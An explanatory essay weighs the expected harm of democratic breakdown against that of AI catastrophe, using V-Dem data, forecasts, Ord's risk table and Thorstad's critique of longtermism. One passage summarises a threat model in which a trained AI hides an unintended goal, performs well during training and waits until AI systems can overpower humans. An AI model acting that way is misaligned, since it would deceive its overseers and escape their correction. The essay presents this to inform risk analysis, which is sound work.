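# Comparing the expected harm of democratic breakdown with the expected harm of AI catastrophe

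## What is being compared, and how expected harm is calculated

Comparing the expected harm of democratic breakdown and AI catastrophe can help a foundation or a government official decide where to direct limited money, working time or political attention. Democratic breakdown is fairly likely and familiar. Democracies have turned into autocracies many times, political scientists have studied how it happened, and some of those countries have become democracies again. A catastrophe caused by advanced artificial intelligence has no precedent, and informed people disagree widely about its probability. In its worst form, it would leave nobody alive to recover.

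The usual way to make such a choice is to compare expected harm, which is the probability of each outcome multiplied by how bad it would be, summed over the possible outcomes. Most of the difficulty is in deciding, before calculating, what counts as the outcome and which years to include.

### Backsliding and breakdown

Democratic backsliding is the gradual weakening of elections, courts, press freedom and other checks in a country that is still a democracy. Democratic breakdown is the change of a democracy into an autocracy, after which voters can no longer remove the government in fair elections. Backsliding only sometimes ends in breakdown, so a country can clearly be backsliding while breakdown remains unlikely.

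The most widely used yardstick comes from V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a research project based at the University of Gothenburg that collects ratings from several thousand country experts. Its data sort countries into four regime types, which Our World in Data's *The “Regimes of the World” data* explains in plain terms:

- In a closed autocracy, citizens do not choose both the chief executive and the legislature in multi-party elections.
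- In an electoral autocracy, they do, but they lack the freedoms of speech and association that would make those elections free and fair.
- In an electoral democracy, the elections are free and fair.
- A liberal democracy adds equality before the law, individual rights, and courts and a legislature that constrain the executive.

The border between democracy and autocracy runs between the second type and the third, so a country that drops from "liberal democracy" to the second type is still a democracy. The United States has just made that move. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) records that the American score on V-Dem's liberal democracy index, which runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.79 in 2023 to 0.57 in 2025, and that the country left the top category for the first time in over 50 years. The report describes the 2025 fall as the largest one-year drop in American history.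 It still classes the United States as an electoral democracy, near the upper edge of that category, so in the terms above the country has undergone severe backsliding without breakdown. The report also finds the electoral parts of the score stable, but V-Dem reassesses its election indicators only in election years, so the 2025 figure for those parts rests on the 2024 vote.

The borders between regime types are somewhat arbitrary. To count as a democracy, a country needs, among other things, a score above 0.5 on V-Dem's electoral index. Zambia scored 0.49 from 1994 to 2004 and was classed as an electoral autocracy. In 2005 it rose just above 0.5 and became an electoral democracy, though Our World in Data notes that its institutions had barely changed. Nord and colleagues count 87 democracies at the end of 2025, but the number could be anywhere from 74 to 95 once they allow for measurement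 error. Lührmann, Tannenberg and Lindberg, who devised the four types, found that their classification disagreed with older datasets on 7% to 12% of country-years, mostly because they classed manipulated regimes as autocracies more readily. These differences affect any base rate, meaning how often an event has happened in comparable past cases, because a different dataset will give a different count of breakdowns.

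Some of the countries V-Dem classes as electoral autocracies still hold elections that the government can lose. Mauritius fell into that category in 2023, voters removed its government in 2024, and by 2025 it was a democracy again. Nord and colleagues list it as a breakdown followed by a quick recovery. Under the stricter definition, in which fair elections can no longer remove the government, it is doubtful that Mauritius broke down at all. A forecast of autocracy by V-Dem's measure therefore describes a milder and more likely outcome than a forecast of a regime that voters cannot remove.

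### Global and existential catastrophe

A global catastrophe is an event that kills at least 10% of humanity within a few years, the threshold used in the main forecasting tournament on such risks. With just over eight billion people alive, that means more than 800 million deaths. The deaths of all 343 million people in the United States would be about 4% of humanity, well below the threshold.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. If a war killed a billion people and the survivors rebuilt, it would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one. Lock-in is a situation that is practically impossible to reverse, and stable totalitarianism is a totalitarian regime that lasts for many centuries or forever. If such a regime covered the world, it could be an existential catastrophe even if it killed far fewer than 10% of humanity.

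An AI catastrophe is a global or existential catastrophe caused by advanced AI, and these two kinds should have separate probabilities. Democratic breakdown and AI catastrophe can also overlap, since a small group might use AI to gain large and unchecked power over everyone else. Even an ordinary democratic breakdown could be a risk factor, meaning it could raise the probability of an existential catastrophe without being one itself.

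In a January 2021 discussion of American "Collapse", the probabilities cited for the next 50 years ranged from 0.5% to about 20%, almost entirely because they covered different events. Cullen (2021), in *EA and the Possible Decline of the US*, put the chance of "Collapse" at more than 0.5%. The term meant collapse, break-up or radical transformation, and so included civil war, the end of democratic rule and an amicable legal split. Nuño Sempere replied that 0.5% sounded reasonable, but that he could go up to a couple of percentage points if something like the fall of the Soviet Union counted. David Denkenberger asked about nuclear war with Russia, which had about a 20% chance over the same period on the estimate he used. Cullen conceded that a decline caused by nuclear war would meet the stated definition, though it was not what the post was meant to cover.

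### A small example of expected harm

Write *p* for the probability of each outcome and *s* for its severity. Then

expected harm = *p*₁*s*₁ + *p*₂*s*₂ + *p*₃*s*₃ + …

where the outcomes must not overlap, or the same harm enters the sum twice. Suppose that one point of severity is a harm as bad as a million deaths, and take the next ten years. The probabilities below are made up for easy arithmetic, and so are the severities of the two breakdowns.

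| Outcome | Probability | Severity | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakdown in a large country, soon reversed | 15% | 2 | 0.3 |
| Breakdown that lasts for decades and brings war | 5% | 50 | 2.5 |
| AI catastrophe that kills 10% of humanity | 0.1% | 800 | 0.8 |
| AI catastrophe that ends in extinction | 0.01% | 8,000 | 0.8 |

The expected harm is 2.8 points for democratic breakdown and 1.6 for AI catastrophe, so breakdown is the larger. But the 8,000 points for extinction count only the people alive today. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future, including the lives of people not yet born, is a key moral priority. Someone who holds this view will also want to count the generations that extinction would prevent. If counting them made extinction ten times worse, at 80,000 points (many would go far higher), the last row would become 8 and the total for AI catastrophe would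 rise to 8.8. AI catastrophe would then be the larger expected harm, with every probability unchanged.

Nearly all of the expected harm of breakdown comes from the less likely, long-lasting case. Giving only the overall probability of breakdown, here 20%, would hide that.

### Forecasts with different end dates

Forecasts rarely cover the same years. Political questions tend to run to the next election or the end of the decade, and questions about extinction often run to 2100. To compare them, the simplest method is to assume a constant yearly risk *h*. The chance of getting through one year is then 1 − *h*, the chance of getting through *n* years is (1 − *h*)ⁿ, and the chance that the event happens at least once is

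*P* = 1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ.

Turned round, this gives the yearly risk behind a forecast: *h* = 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*n*).

A 10% chance of democratic breakdown within five years implies a much higher yearly risk than a 10% chance of AI catastrophe within 75 years. With these invented forecasts, the yearly risks are about 2.1% and 0.14%, a fifteenfold difference. The chance of breakdown is 19% over ten years and 79% over 75 years, while the chance of AI catastrophe is 1.4% and 10% over the same periods.

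Multiplying the yearly risk by the number of years gives roughly the same result as the formula when the risk is small, but overstates the total when the risk is larger. Denkenberger's 20% came from a yearly risk of 0.38%, for which multiplication gives 19% over 50 years and the formula gives 17%. *Destabilization of the United States* (2024) cites research that found a 4% yearly chance of civil conflict in countries with a regime between democracy and autocracy and with politics organised along ethnic lines (the author is unsure whether the United States is one of them). Over 50 years, the formula turns that 4% into 87%, while multiplication gives 200%, which is impossible for a probability.

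Even the 87% figure is doubtful, because a constant yearly risk is a poor description of how democracies fail. The risk depends on who governs and on what has already been weakened. Brazil and Poland were both backsliding until an election replaced the government, in 2022 and 2023 respectively. The international climate also changes. Nord and colleagues count 12 countries moving towards autocracy in 2005 and 44 in 2025. A breakdown can also be reversed. Bolivia's democracy broke down over the annulled election of 2019 and was restored by 2021. A democracy is therefore more likely to break down at some point before 2100 than to be an autocracy in 2100. This distinction doesn't arise for extinction, which is permanent.

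The assumption of a constant yearly risk is, if anything, less realistic for AI, because the risk depends on what AI systems can do and how much control people give them, and both are changing fast. A forecaster might think the risk is small this year, high when AI systems first become able to overpower human control, and small again if humanity gets through that period safely. If six of the ten percentage points in the 75-year forecast fall in the first decade, the ten-year risk is 6%, more than four times the figure from the constant-rate conversion.

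Uncertainty about the rate itself causes a subtler error. Suppose a forecaster thinks a country's yearly risk of breakdown is equally likely to be 4% or 0.2%. The average five-year risk is just under 10%, and extending it to 75 years with the formula gives 78%. But calculating the 75-year risk separately for each rate and then averaging gives only 55%. The second figure is lower because a country that has survived for decades probably has the lower rate, which the formula doesn't take into account. Extending a short forecast over a long period therefore tends to exaggerate the risk, even when the true rate never changes.

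### The size of a risk and the value of more effort

A single grant reduces a risk only slightly, so the decision depends on the change in expected harm per extra dollar or hour. In the version of the example where AI catastrophe stood at 8.8 points and democratic breakdown at 2.8, if a million dollars would remove either one ten-thousandth of the AI risk or one thousandth of the breakdown risk, it would avert 0.00088 points if spent on AI and 0.0028 if spent on breakdown. The money would therefore do about three times as much good if spent on breakdown, even though that is the smaller risk. Different assumptions about what the money can do could make AI the better use of it.

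Nobody can measure such reductions directly, so people who compare causes usually consider three things instead: importance (how large the problem is), tractability (how far effort can reduce it) and neglectedness (how little is already being done). Neglectedness matters because the first people to work on a problem can take the most promising projects. Expected harm mainly measures importance, so a person can accept every number in the table and still reasonably give to either cause.

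Some work also has more than one benefit, and counting only its effect on one risk will undervalue it. A commenter on Cullen's post, kbog, objected that voting reform might make American collapse less likely but that its other political effects mattered much more, and that collapse was "mostly unnecessary baggage" in the argument for reform.

### How the debate arose

Much of this argument has taken place among effective altruists, who try to work out where money and time do the most good. Cullen published the post on American collapse on 8 January 2021, two days after rioters stormed the Capitol in Washington. He wrote that collapse was neither imminent nor likely, and probably a lower priority than the movement's top causes. But he tentatively argued that some scenarios could be so bad, for instance if control over nuclear weapons failed, that somebody ought to look into them. David Manheim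 replied that even a bad collapse would probably take decades, that other countries would make up for much of the loss, and that humanity would very likely be fine. He therefore ranked the problem well below many other longtermist causes. His argument was mainly about severity, and people who put AI first still make the same point.

*Destabilization of the United States* took nearly the opposite position. Its author drafted it in 2022 for a competition in which Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, invited proposals for new cause areas, and published a longer version in July 2024, just after an assassination attempt on Donald Trump. The essay argued that destabilization could set back work on AI, pandemics and climate at once, and might even cascade into an existential catastrophe. The author was much less sure about remedies, and acknowledged that the cost-effectiveness of most was very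 unclear. In a discussion of another essay, *Averting autocracy in the United States of America*, one commenter called fears for American democracy hyperbolic and often partisan, pointed out that the transfer of power after Trump's first term had eventually happened, and offered to bet that democracy would not fall.

The subject returned in 2025 and 2026, during Trump's second term. An anonymous post, *Are US EAs prepared for democratic backsliding*, asked what would happen to the effective altruism movement's work, and warned that politically powerful AI magnates could use the state against people who wanted to slow them down. *American effective altruists should probably donate to political candidates* gave as one reason that an authoritarian America would harm every other country too.

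In October 2025, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum collected prediction-market odds and expert opinion on authoritarian capture of the US government. Its follow-up, *Prediction Markets Are Structurally Inaccurate When Forecasting Democratic Decline*, reported that the median market across nine questions had moved by only 3 percentage points, while expert ratings of American democracy had fallen by 14 points on a 100-point scale. The follow-up attributes the gap to flaws in the markets, which trade thinly on questions that take years to settle. That may be right, but the gap alone does not prove it. The experts were rating how democratic the country is now, while the market odds were estimates of whether something worse will happen later. Both figures could be accurate if the country backslides a long way without breaking down.

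## The case for putting AI catastrophe first

People who put AI catastrophe first usually accept that democratic breakdown is more likely. But they argue that the chance of AI catastrophe is far from negligible, and that its harm would be great enough to outweigh the difference in probability. In the worst case, everyone alive would die and no later generations would exist. A country that loses its democracy can try again, as Bolivia did within two years, but humanity could not recover from extinction. On this view, even a slight cut in the risk from AI is worth more than a large cut in the risk of breakdown.

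The case depends mostly on the later generations that extinction would prevent. *High risk, low reward* (Thorstad, 2023) begins with a comparison the philosopher Derek Parfit made in 1984 between a war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everyone. The death tolls differ by 1% of the population, about 80 million people today. Yet Parfit thought the second war would be many times worse, because even a few survivors of the first could rebuild, and humanity might then go on for a very long time.

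Later writers, including Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, concluded from this that if humanity could otherwise flourish for billions of years, almost any reduction in the chance of extinction has enormous expected value. For example, if the future would hold a million centuries as good as this one, lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million would be worth a century of human life. The general claim, which Thorstad calls the astronomical value thesis, is that the best available ways of reducing existential risk today have astronomical value. Harris notes in *Summary*, a plain-language account of Thorstad's paper, that some people therefore rank such work far above tackling poverty, inequality or racial injustice. They would presumably rank it above protecting democracy too.

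The claim that there would be no second attempt needs more defence for AI than for an asteroid, since people normally notice a faulty machine and fix it. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, sketch why people might be unable to do that with AI. Developers train an AI system by rewarding outputs that score well, and the system can end up with a goal they did not intend. Researchers trained one model to win a video game by reaching a coin at the right of the stage. When they moved the coin, the model kept heading right. Such mistakes had done little harm when Shulman and Thornley wrote, because developers could switch a system off or retrain it. But a much more capable system might learn that it would fail at its goal if anyone switched it off, which would give it reason to perform well in training and hide that goal until AI systems together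 could defeat any human response. Competition adds to the danger, because the company that most underestimates the risk is the most likely to go ahead.

The video game is good evidence that training can give a system the wrong goal. The argument also depends on the prediction that a future system could hide such a goal and then overpower everyone. If people could still correct the system, they could learn from an AI disaster as they do from other accidents.

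### Ord's estimates

In a table in *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimates the chance that each of these risks will cause an existential catastrophe within the next 100 years.

| Source of risk | Ord's estimate (2020) |
|---|---|
| All natural risks (asteroids, volcanoes and so on) | 1 in 10,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
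| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Unforeseen risks from human activity | 1 in 30 |
| Other risks from human activity | 1 in 50 |
| All risks together | 1 in 6 |

Unaligned AI is AI whose goals differ from the ones people meant it to have. Ord reached his estimate of 1 in 10 by multiplying a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120 by a 20% chance that an existential catastrophe follows if it arrives. Someone who keeps Ord's 20% but now thinks human-level AI is nearly certain this century would get almost 1 in 5. Ord rounded his risk estimates heavily and warned that each could easily be three times too high or too low. The estimates also assume that humanity makes a serious effort to reduce the risks. Without that effort, he would roughly double his estimate of existential risk from all causes,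 to about 1 in 3.

Ord's table has no separate row for democratic breakdown. He puts dystopias from which humanity never recovers among the "other" risks, which have a combined probability of 1 in 50 and also include nanotechnology, aliens, microbes brought back from other planets and extreme scientific experiments. Permanent dystopia therefore gets at most a fifth of the probability he gives to unaligned AI. However, Ord also mentions the deliberate misuse of very powerful AI, which could include a ruler using it to stay in power forever, and he does not make clear whether he counts this under unaligned AI or the "other" risks.

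An ordinary breakdown is missing because Ord's definition excludes any harm from which humanity eventually recovers, even if that takes thousands of years. For example, Shulman and Thornley note that Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at about 5%, fifty times his figure for a nuclear existential catastrophe. A political collapse that ruined hundreds of millions of lives for two generations would likewise count only as a risk factor for something worse. The table therefore can't be used to tell whether AI or democratic breakdown has the greater expected harm, because it leaves out most of the harm that breakdown would do.

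Ord revisited the estimates in *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, without changing them much. He judged that the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen, while the picture for pandemics and AI was mixed. On AI, he welcomed the new interest from governments and worried about the race between large technology companies. He took some comfort that language models were not inherently agents, meaning systems that act in the world to achieve goals. There is less reason for that comfort now. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, mentions a hack, powered by language models, of the AI company Hugging Face's servers.

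On a later podcast from The Generalist, Ord still put the chance of a civilisation-ending catastrophe this century at roughly one in six. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in July 2026, he said that an explosion in capability from AI systems improving their own successors was credible but probably would not happen. He also thought that artificial general intelligence could easily be more than a decade away. A later arrival would give people more time to prepare, but it would still fall well within the century his estimate covers.

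Harford quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor object, in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, that no validated method supports any such estimate. But the argument for putting AI first can hold even if the probability is much lower than Hubinger's estimate, and it doesn't have to count future generations.

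### Counting only people alive now

A 1% chance of killing everyone alive today is 0.01 × 8 billion = 80 million expected deaths. Ord's estimate of a 10% risk per century is about 1% per decade if the risk is constant. Some of the existential catastrophes he counts would leave people alive but powerless, so the expected deaths would be somewhat fewer.

If democratic breakdown has a probability of 20%, it would have to do as much harm, on average, as 400 million deaths to match 80 million expected deaths. That is more than the population of the United States. A breakdown could do that much harm if it led to a nuclear war, or if misery and lost freedom across several countries were given enough weight, but most past breakdowns have done far less.

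Small reductions in the risk look valuable by the same arithmetic. *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026) describes the reasoning of Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician who left research in the field for AI safety. Tsimerman reasons that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation. That figure is right if 0.1% means a tenth of a percentage point, such as a fall from 10% to 9.9%. If it means a thousandth of a 10% risk, the figure is about 800,000.

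Shulman and Thornley turn this kind of reasoning into a standard cost-benefit analysis for the US government. Their global catastrophe is an event that kills at least 5 billion people, a much higher bar than 10% of humanity. They start from Ord's figures of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war, and treat the three as independent:

1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) ≈ 17% per century.

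At a constant rate, that is about 1.85% per decade. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, so an average American alive today has roughly a 1% chance of being killed this way within ten years, about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident. The AI part of this estimate errs on the high side because it assumes that every AI catastrophe Ord counts would kill billions. Shulman and Thornley also acknowledge that the most dangerous period for AI may be more than ten years away.

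They then propose a package of measures against all three dangers, costing less than $400 billion over a decade, and claim that it would lower the ten-year risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. That reduction would save 181,500 American lives in expectation. US agencies value such savings using the value of a statistical life, which they estimate from what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Even if the whole benefit came at the end of the decade and was discounted at 7% a year, it would be worth $646 billion today, well above the cost. This total excludes deaths outside the United States and any benefits other than the lives saved. About 80% of the benefit would go to Americans who are already alive.

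The prices and discount rate are cautious, so the result depends mostly on the assumed 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley defend that figure by asking the reader to imagine a huge set of possible worlds consistent with what we know, and to agree that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. They think 0.5 points is closer to the truth, which would make the benefit several times the cost. But if the package prevented a catastrophe in only one world in 2,000, its benefit on their cautious assumptions would fall to $323 billion, less than its cost.

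AI also accounts for very little of the spending. The priced items total about $320 billion. AI safety and governance might cost up to $10 billion of that, and nearly all the rest would go on pandemics. As a whole, then, the calculation supports a programme of biological defence with some AI research. The AI research looks like a bargain on its own, since at the same prices $10 billion would pay for itself if it lowered the ten-year risk by about one in 65,000. But passing a cost-benefit test shows only that a programme is worth its price. A programme to protect elections might also pass, and a government could then fund both.

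Shulman and Thornley think governments should not act on the longtermist version of the argument. Many people do not accept that it would be an overwhelming moral loss if future generations never existed. A government that did accept it would also have reason to impose extreme sacrifices on living people for tiny reductions in risk, for example by cutting pensions and medical care, and voters would remove it from office. Shulman and Thornley argue that going so far would also achieve little, because the most effective work on AI and pandemics already passes the ordinary cost-benefit test. For measures that would mainly help future people, such as a refuge from which survivors could rebuild civilisation, they think the government should spend whatever its citizens are willing to pay. If each American were willing to pay $5 a year, that would be $1.65 billion annually.

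### Thorstad's objection

Thorstad disputes the longtermist version of the argument, though he grants its premise that future people matter as much as present ones. He argues that a high risk of extinction makes the future worth less, because humanity probably won't be around for most of it.

The model in *High risk, low reward* gives every century of human existence the same value *v* and the same risk of extinction *r*. Humanity gets through this century with probability 1 − *r*, through this century and the next with probability (1 − *r*)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

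*V* = *v*[(1 − *r*) + (1 − *r*)² + (1 − *r*)³ + …].

Each term is the previous one multiplied by 1 − *r*, so this is a geometric series, and it adds up to

*V* = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

If the risk is 20% per century, the whole future is worth only four times as much as one century, but if the risk is 0.1%, it is worth 999 times as much.

Now suppose that some action cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, and leaves later centuries as they were. The chance of surviving this century rises by *fr*. Survival is worth *v* for this century plus *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* for everything after it, which comes to *v*/*r*. The gain is the extra chance multiplied by what survival is worth:

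*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.

The risk cancels out, so the gain doesn't depend on it. If *r* = 20% and *f* = 10%, the chance of surviving the century rises from 80% to 82%. Survival is worth 5*v*, so the gain is 0.02 × 5*v* = 0.1*v*, a tenth of the value of one century. If *r* = 2%, the same proportional cut raises the chance of survival only from 98% to 98.2%, but survival is worth 50*v*, so the gain is again 0.1*v*. Even eliminating this century's risk would gain no more than *v*.

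It may be fairer to compare cuts of the same absolute size, since halving a large risk is probably harder than halving a small one. This makes the result worse for anyone who thinks the risk is high, because a given cut is worth less when the risk is higher. A cut of one percentage point gains 0.01*v*/*r*, which is 0.05*v* when the risk is 20% and 0.5*v* when it is 2%.

If Ord's total risk of one in six recurred every century, lowering the risk from AI from 10% to 9% would gain 0.06*v, or about six years of human civilisation. That benefit is enormous but no longer astronomical, so other causes could compete with it. For example, preventing a loss of 6% of all human welfare for a century would be worth just as much.

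Letting the value of each century grow over time strengthens the longtermist case, but mostly when the risk is low. Suppose value grows with the square of the number of centuries, so that the tenth century is worth a hundred times as much as this one, whose value is *v*. A 10% cut in this century's risk then gains 4.5*v* if the risk is 20% per century, and 49,950*v* if it is 0.2%. Cutting the risk in every century also adds little when the risk is high. If all centuries have equal value and the risk is 20%, a 10% cut in every century gains only five-ninths of *v*.

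Thorstad later argued, in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2024), that correcting three common errors also brings the value of work on existential risk far below the leading estimates. Neither result does much to weaken Shulman and Thornley's calculation, because it doesn't count future generations. Thorstad accepts that benefits to people alive today could alone justify some work on existential risk.

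### The reply that the danger is temporary

Most people who think the risk is high expect it to drop for good once humanity learns to manage its recently acquired means of destroying itself. The astronomer Carl Sagan called the current period the "time of perils". Ord calls the safer condition beyond it "existential security", and in his 2024 talk he said that humanity could make substantial progress towards it over decades.

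If that is right, the objection largely fails. Suppose the risk is *r* for *N* centuries, including this one, and then falls permanently to a lower level *s*. A future at the lower risk is worth *v*(1 − *s*)/*s*, by the same formula as before, and cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* gains

*fv*[1 − (1 − *r*)ᴺ] + *fr*(1 − *r*)ᴺ⁻¹ × *v*(1 − *s*)/*s*.

The part before the plus sign is the gain during the dangerous centuries, and it is always less than *v*. The rest is the extra chance of reaching safety, multiplied by what safety is worth. With *r* = 20%, *f* = 10%, two dangerous centuries and a later risk of 0.1%, the parts come to 0.036*v* and 15.98*v*. The total is about 16*v*, or 160 times the gain in the simple model. (One sentence in Thorstad's draft gives 160 centuries for this case, but the formula and the paper's own table both give 16.) Other values show how much depends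 on the length of the danger and on how safe the world becomes afterwards:

| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 16*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.01% | 160*v* | 26.9*v* | 0.1*v* |

Thorstad illustrates the difference between a brief danger and a lasting one with the example of a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts for a weekend and the person will probably live a long life afterwards, it makes sense to spend a great deal on surviving. If it lasts all year, they will almost certainly die whatever they do, and may as well enjoy the time left.

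Thorstad doubts that the period of high risk will be short. Sagan and Ord hoped that humanity would grow wiser, but Thorstad finds little detail on how this would happen or why it would cut the risk so steeply. In Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model, richer societies spend more on safety until the risk approaches zero. But the model treats consumption as the source of risk, whereas the dangers from AI and engineered diseases come mainly from new technology. Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids, but is unlikely to protect it from a hostile superintelligence any time soon. Rendall (2024) criticizes Thorstad in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, but agrees that humanity's long-run prospects look poor without "a real game-changer".

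However, a longtermist need not be confident that the danger is temporary. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, another critique, quotes Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low chance of surviving for a billion years. Suppose someone gives only a 10% chance to the most hopeful case in the table, where the gain is 160*v*, and otherwise expects the simple model's 0.1*v*. The expected gain is still about 16*v*. At a 1% chance it is 1.7*v*, which is 17 times what the simple model gives. Thorstad's objection therefore applies fully only to someone who is nearly certain that the risk will stay high. But the 10% is a guess, and if the guess is low enough, the expected gain is no longer astronomical.

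Thorstad also sets aside the possibility that matters most for AI, that advanced AI might itself end the dangerous period. Bostrom suggested that it could do so by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage every other risk. That would make the arrival of AI decisive and greatly strengthen the case for putting it first. But that entity would also hold power over everyone, possibly forever. The model gives every later century the same value *v*, but safe centuries under a permanent tyranny could be worth very little.

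## The case for giving democratic breakdown equal or higher priority

People who rank democratic breakdown level with AI catastrophe, or above it, make four separate claims. First, breakdown is much more probable in the next few years. Second, the harm it does is known from history, while the harm from AI is still a prediction. Third, the chance to prevent it may soon pass, because a government that controls the courts and the election machinery is hard to remove. Fourth, the world needs functioning democracies to handle AI, pandemics and war. They rarely claim that losing a democracy is worse than extinction.

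The last claim matters most in an argument with people who put AI first. They can accept the other three and still put AI first because they think extinction is so much worse. But if nobody can manage AI under a broken political system, they have a reason of their own to protect democracy.

### The odds in the next few years

*Destabilization of the United States* (2022) makes the fullest case. It gives a 60% chance that within ten years the country will fall into civil conflict or authoritarian rule, or at least pass the point of no return, and calls 15% the lowest reasonable estimate. Ord's figure for AI comes to about 1% per decade if the risk is constant over time, though anyone who expects very powerful AI soon would reject that assumption.

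The 60% is based on an argument about polarization. News and social media companies earn more when people keep watching content that angers them, and party primaries reward candidates who please the most committed voters. Each side comes to see the other as a threat to its existence and forgives its own leaders for breaking rules. The author thinks any force strong enough to stop this would have appeared after the January 2021 attack on the Capitol.

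The essay also argues that the attack came closer to disaster than most people realise. One group of rioters got within perhaps 60 feet of fleeing legislators and stopped only when a police officer shot the first of them to come through the barrier. The author thinks that if the day were replayed a hundred times, several replays would end in a destabilizing event, most likely a failed coup followed by civil conflict. Several in a hundred is far below the essay's 60% estimate, so most of that estimate must come from the expectation that polarization will continue and eventually end in collapse. The author admits that there is a strong reason for doubt, which is that millions of Americans said Joe Biden had taken power illegitimately, but only thousands came to Washington to do anything about it. In August 2020 the author correctly predicted violence there but expected at least tens of thousands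 of fighters.

Lintz (2025), in *Prediction markets & many experts think authoritarian capture of the US looks distinctly possible*, relied on public forecasts and expert opinion instead. On 8 October 2025, for example, forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 25% chance that the United States would not be a democracy by 2030. Steven Levitsky, a political scientist who co-wrote *How Democracies Die*, had said that the first two months of Trump's second term were more aggressively authoritarian than almost any comparable case he knew. Lintz asked readers to estimate the probability themselves before looking at the forecasts, and to decide how high it would have to be for them to want more done.

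A former top trader on Manifold, a prediction site that uses play money, replied that several of the quoted markets were very misleading. Some let their creator judge whether democracy had ended. Long-running markets also tend to overprice unlikely events. If an event trades at 5% and a trader thinks the true chance is 1%, correcting the price means locking up 95 cents for perhaps four years to gain 5 cents. Few people bother for a return of about 1.3% a year. Lintz added forecasts from other sites and said that some well-informed people had privately given similar estimates. Another commenter pointed out that Metaculus has far fewer of these flaws.

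One leading Manifold forecaster would not put the chance of an authoritarian takeover above 5% unless the government openly disobeyed the Supreme Court or, at the very least, the Senate abolished the filibuster, which lets a minority block most bills. Even a chance close to 5% within a few years would exceed Ord's estimate of 1% per decade for AI catastrophe, but not Hubinger's of more than 10% within a decade. So the claim that breakdown is much more probable holds if Ord's figure is right, but not if the highest estimates of AI risk are.

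### Known harms and a narrowing window

Vance (2023), in *The Dictatorship Problem*, argues that a dictator can be far less bad than Hitler and still be very bad. She cites some 50,000 executions in Spain after its civil war and the mass arrests in Turkey, where the government also dismissed more than 130,000 people from public service. But a commenter on *Destabilization of the United States* thought that a realistic bad outcome for America would look more like Viktor Orbán's Hungary, with more gerrymandering and political pressure on universities and the media, but with votes still deciding who governs and no economic collapse. The harms of past breakdowns are therefore a limited guide, because people still have to judge which one the next would resemble.

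The claim that time is running out depends on how often countries recover from democratic backsliding. Relying on someone billed as an expert, Lintz first wrote that 70% of backsliding cases end in full autocracy, but corrected this to about 30% after checking. V-Dem researchers had found that 73% of episodes since the mid-1990s were followed by a return towards democracy. The correction weakens the claim considerably, but a roughly 30% chance of lasting autocracy is still high. Some of the recoveries happened because people organised to bring them about, and the 73% figure does not show how many countries would have recovered if nobody had tried.

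In March 2026 a Canadian activist gave a different argument for acting early, in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The activist borrowed an image from Ord's talk about artificial general intelligence. From the valley, a climber can see exactly where the cloud begins, but on the way up no single step takes the climber into it. In the same way, people can defend each small move towards authoritarian rule on its own, and those who wait for an obvious threshold may find that they passed it some time ago. The activist therefore asked readers to decide in advance which specific event would make them change their priorities. This advice is useful for sceptics too. The Manifold forecaster's conditions are one example, and someone who chooses such an event and finds that it hasn't happened has a reason to keep working on AI.

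### Why the subject gets little attention

The activist mainly asked why conferences on effective altruism barely discussed authoritarianism, and listed some respectable reasons: most political turbulence passes, the topic could drag the movement into party conflict, and nobody can run a randomised trial on preventing fascism. But the activist also suspected that many people were worried and kept quiet because they assumed they were alone.

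A commenter who had helped organise an unofficial event on democracy alongside the San Francisco conference gave another explanation. The commenter said that the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the conferences, did not allow talks on the subject there and cited the tax rules for American charities. Those rules forbid campaigning for candidates but permit discussion of policy, and the commenter thought the real reason was fear of the administration. Someone at the Centre who was not directly involved had instead attributed the decision to haste. Individuals worry about the consequences too. *Are US EAs prepared for democratic backsliding* was published anonymously because criticising Trump might harm the writer's career. If fear is keeping people quiet, their silence is poor evidence that they think the problem is small.

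Other people stay out because they distrust how the case is made. A self-described libertarian centrist read *Destabilization of the United States* as an elaborate argument for stopping Trump at all costs. This commenter thought both parties had authoritarian tendencies and listed many Democratic examples, including pressure on social media companies to censor and the prosecutions of Trump. Another commenter replied that threats to democracy need not come equally from both parties, and that a candidate who had tried to steal an election was by definition a threat to democracy. A third agreed that the essay leaned left but thought it hardly mattered, because most of the remedies would work against extremism on either side.

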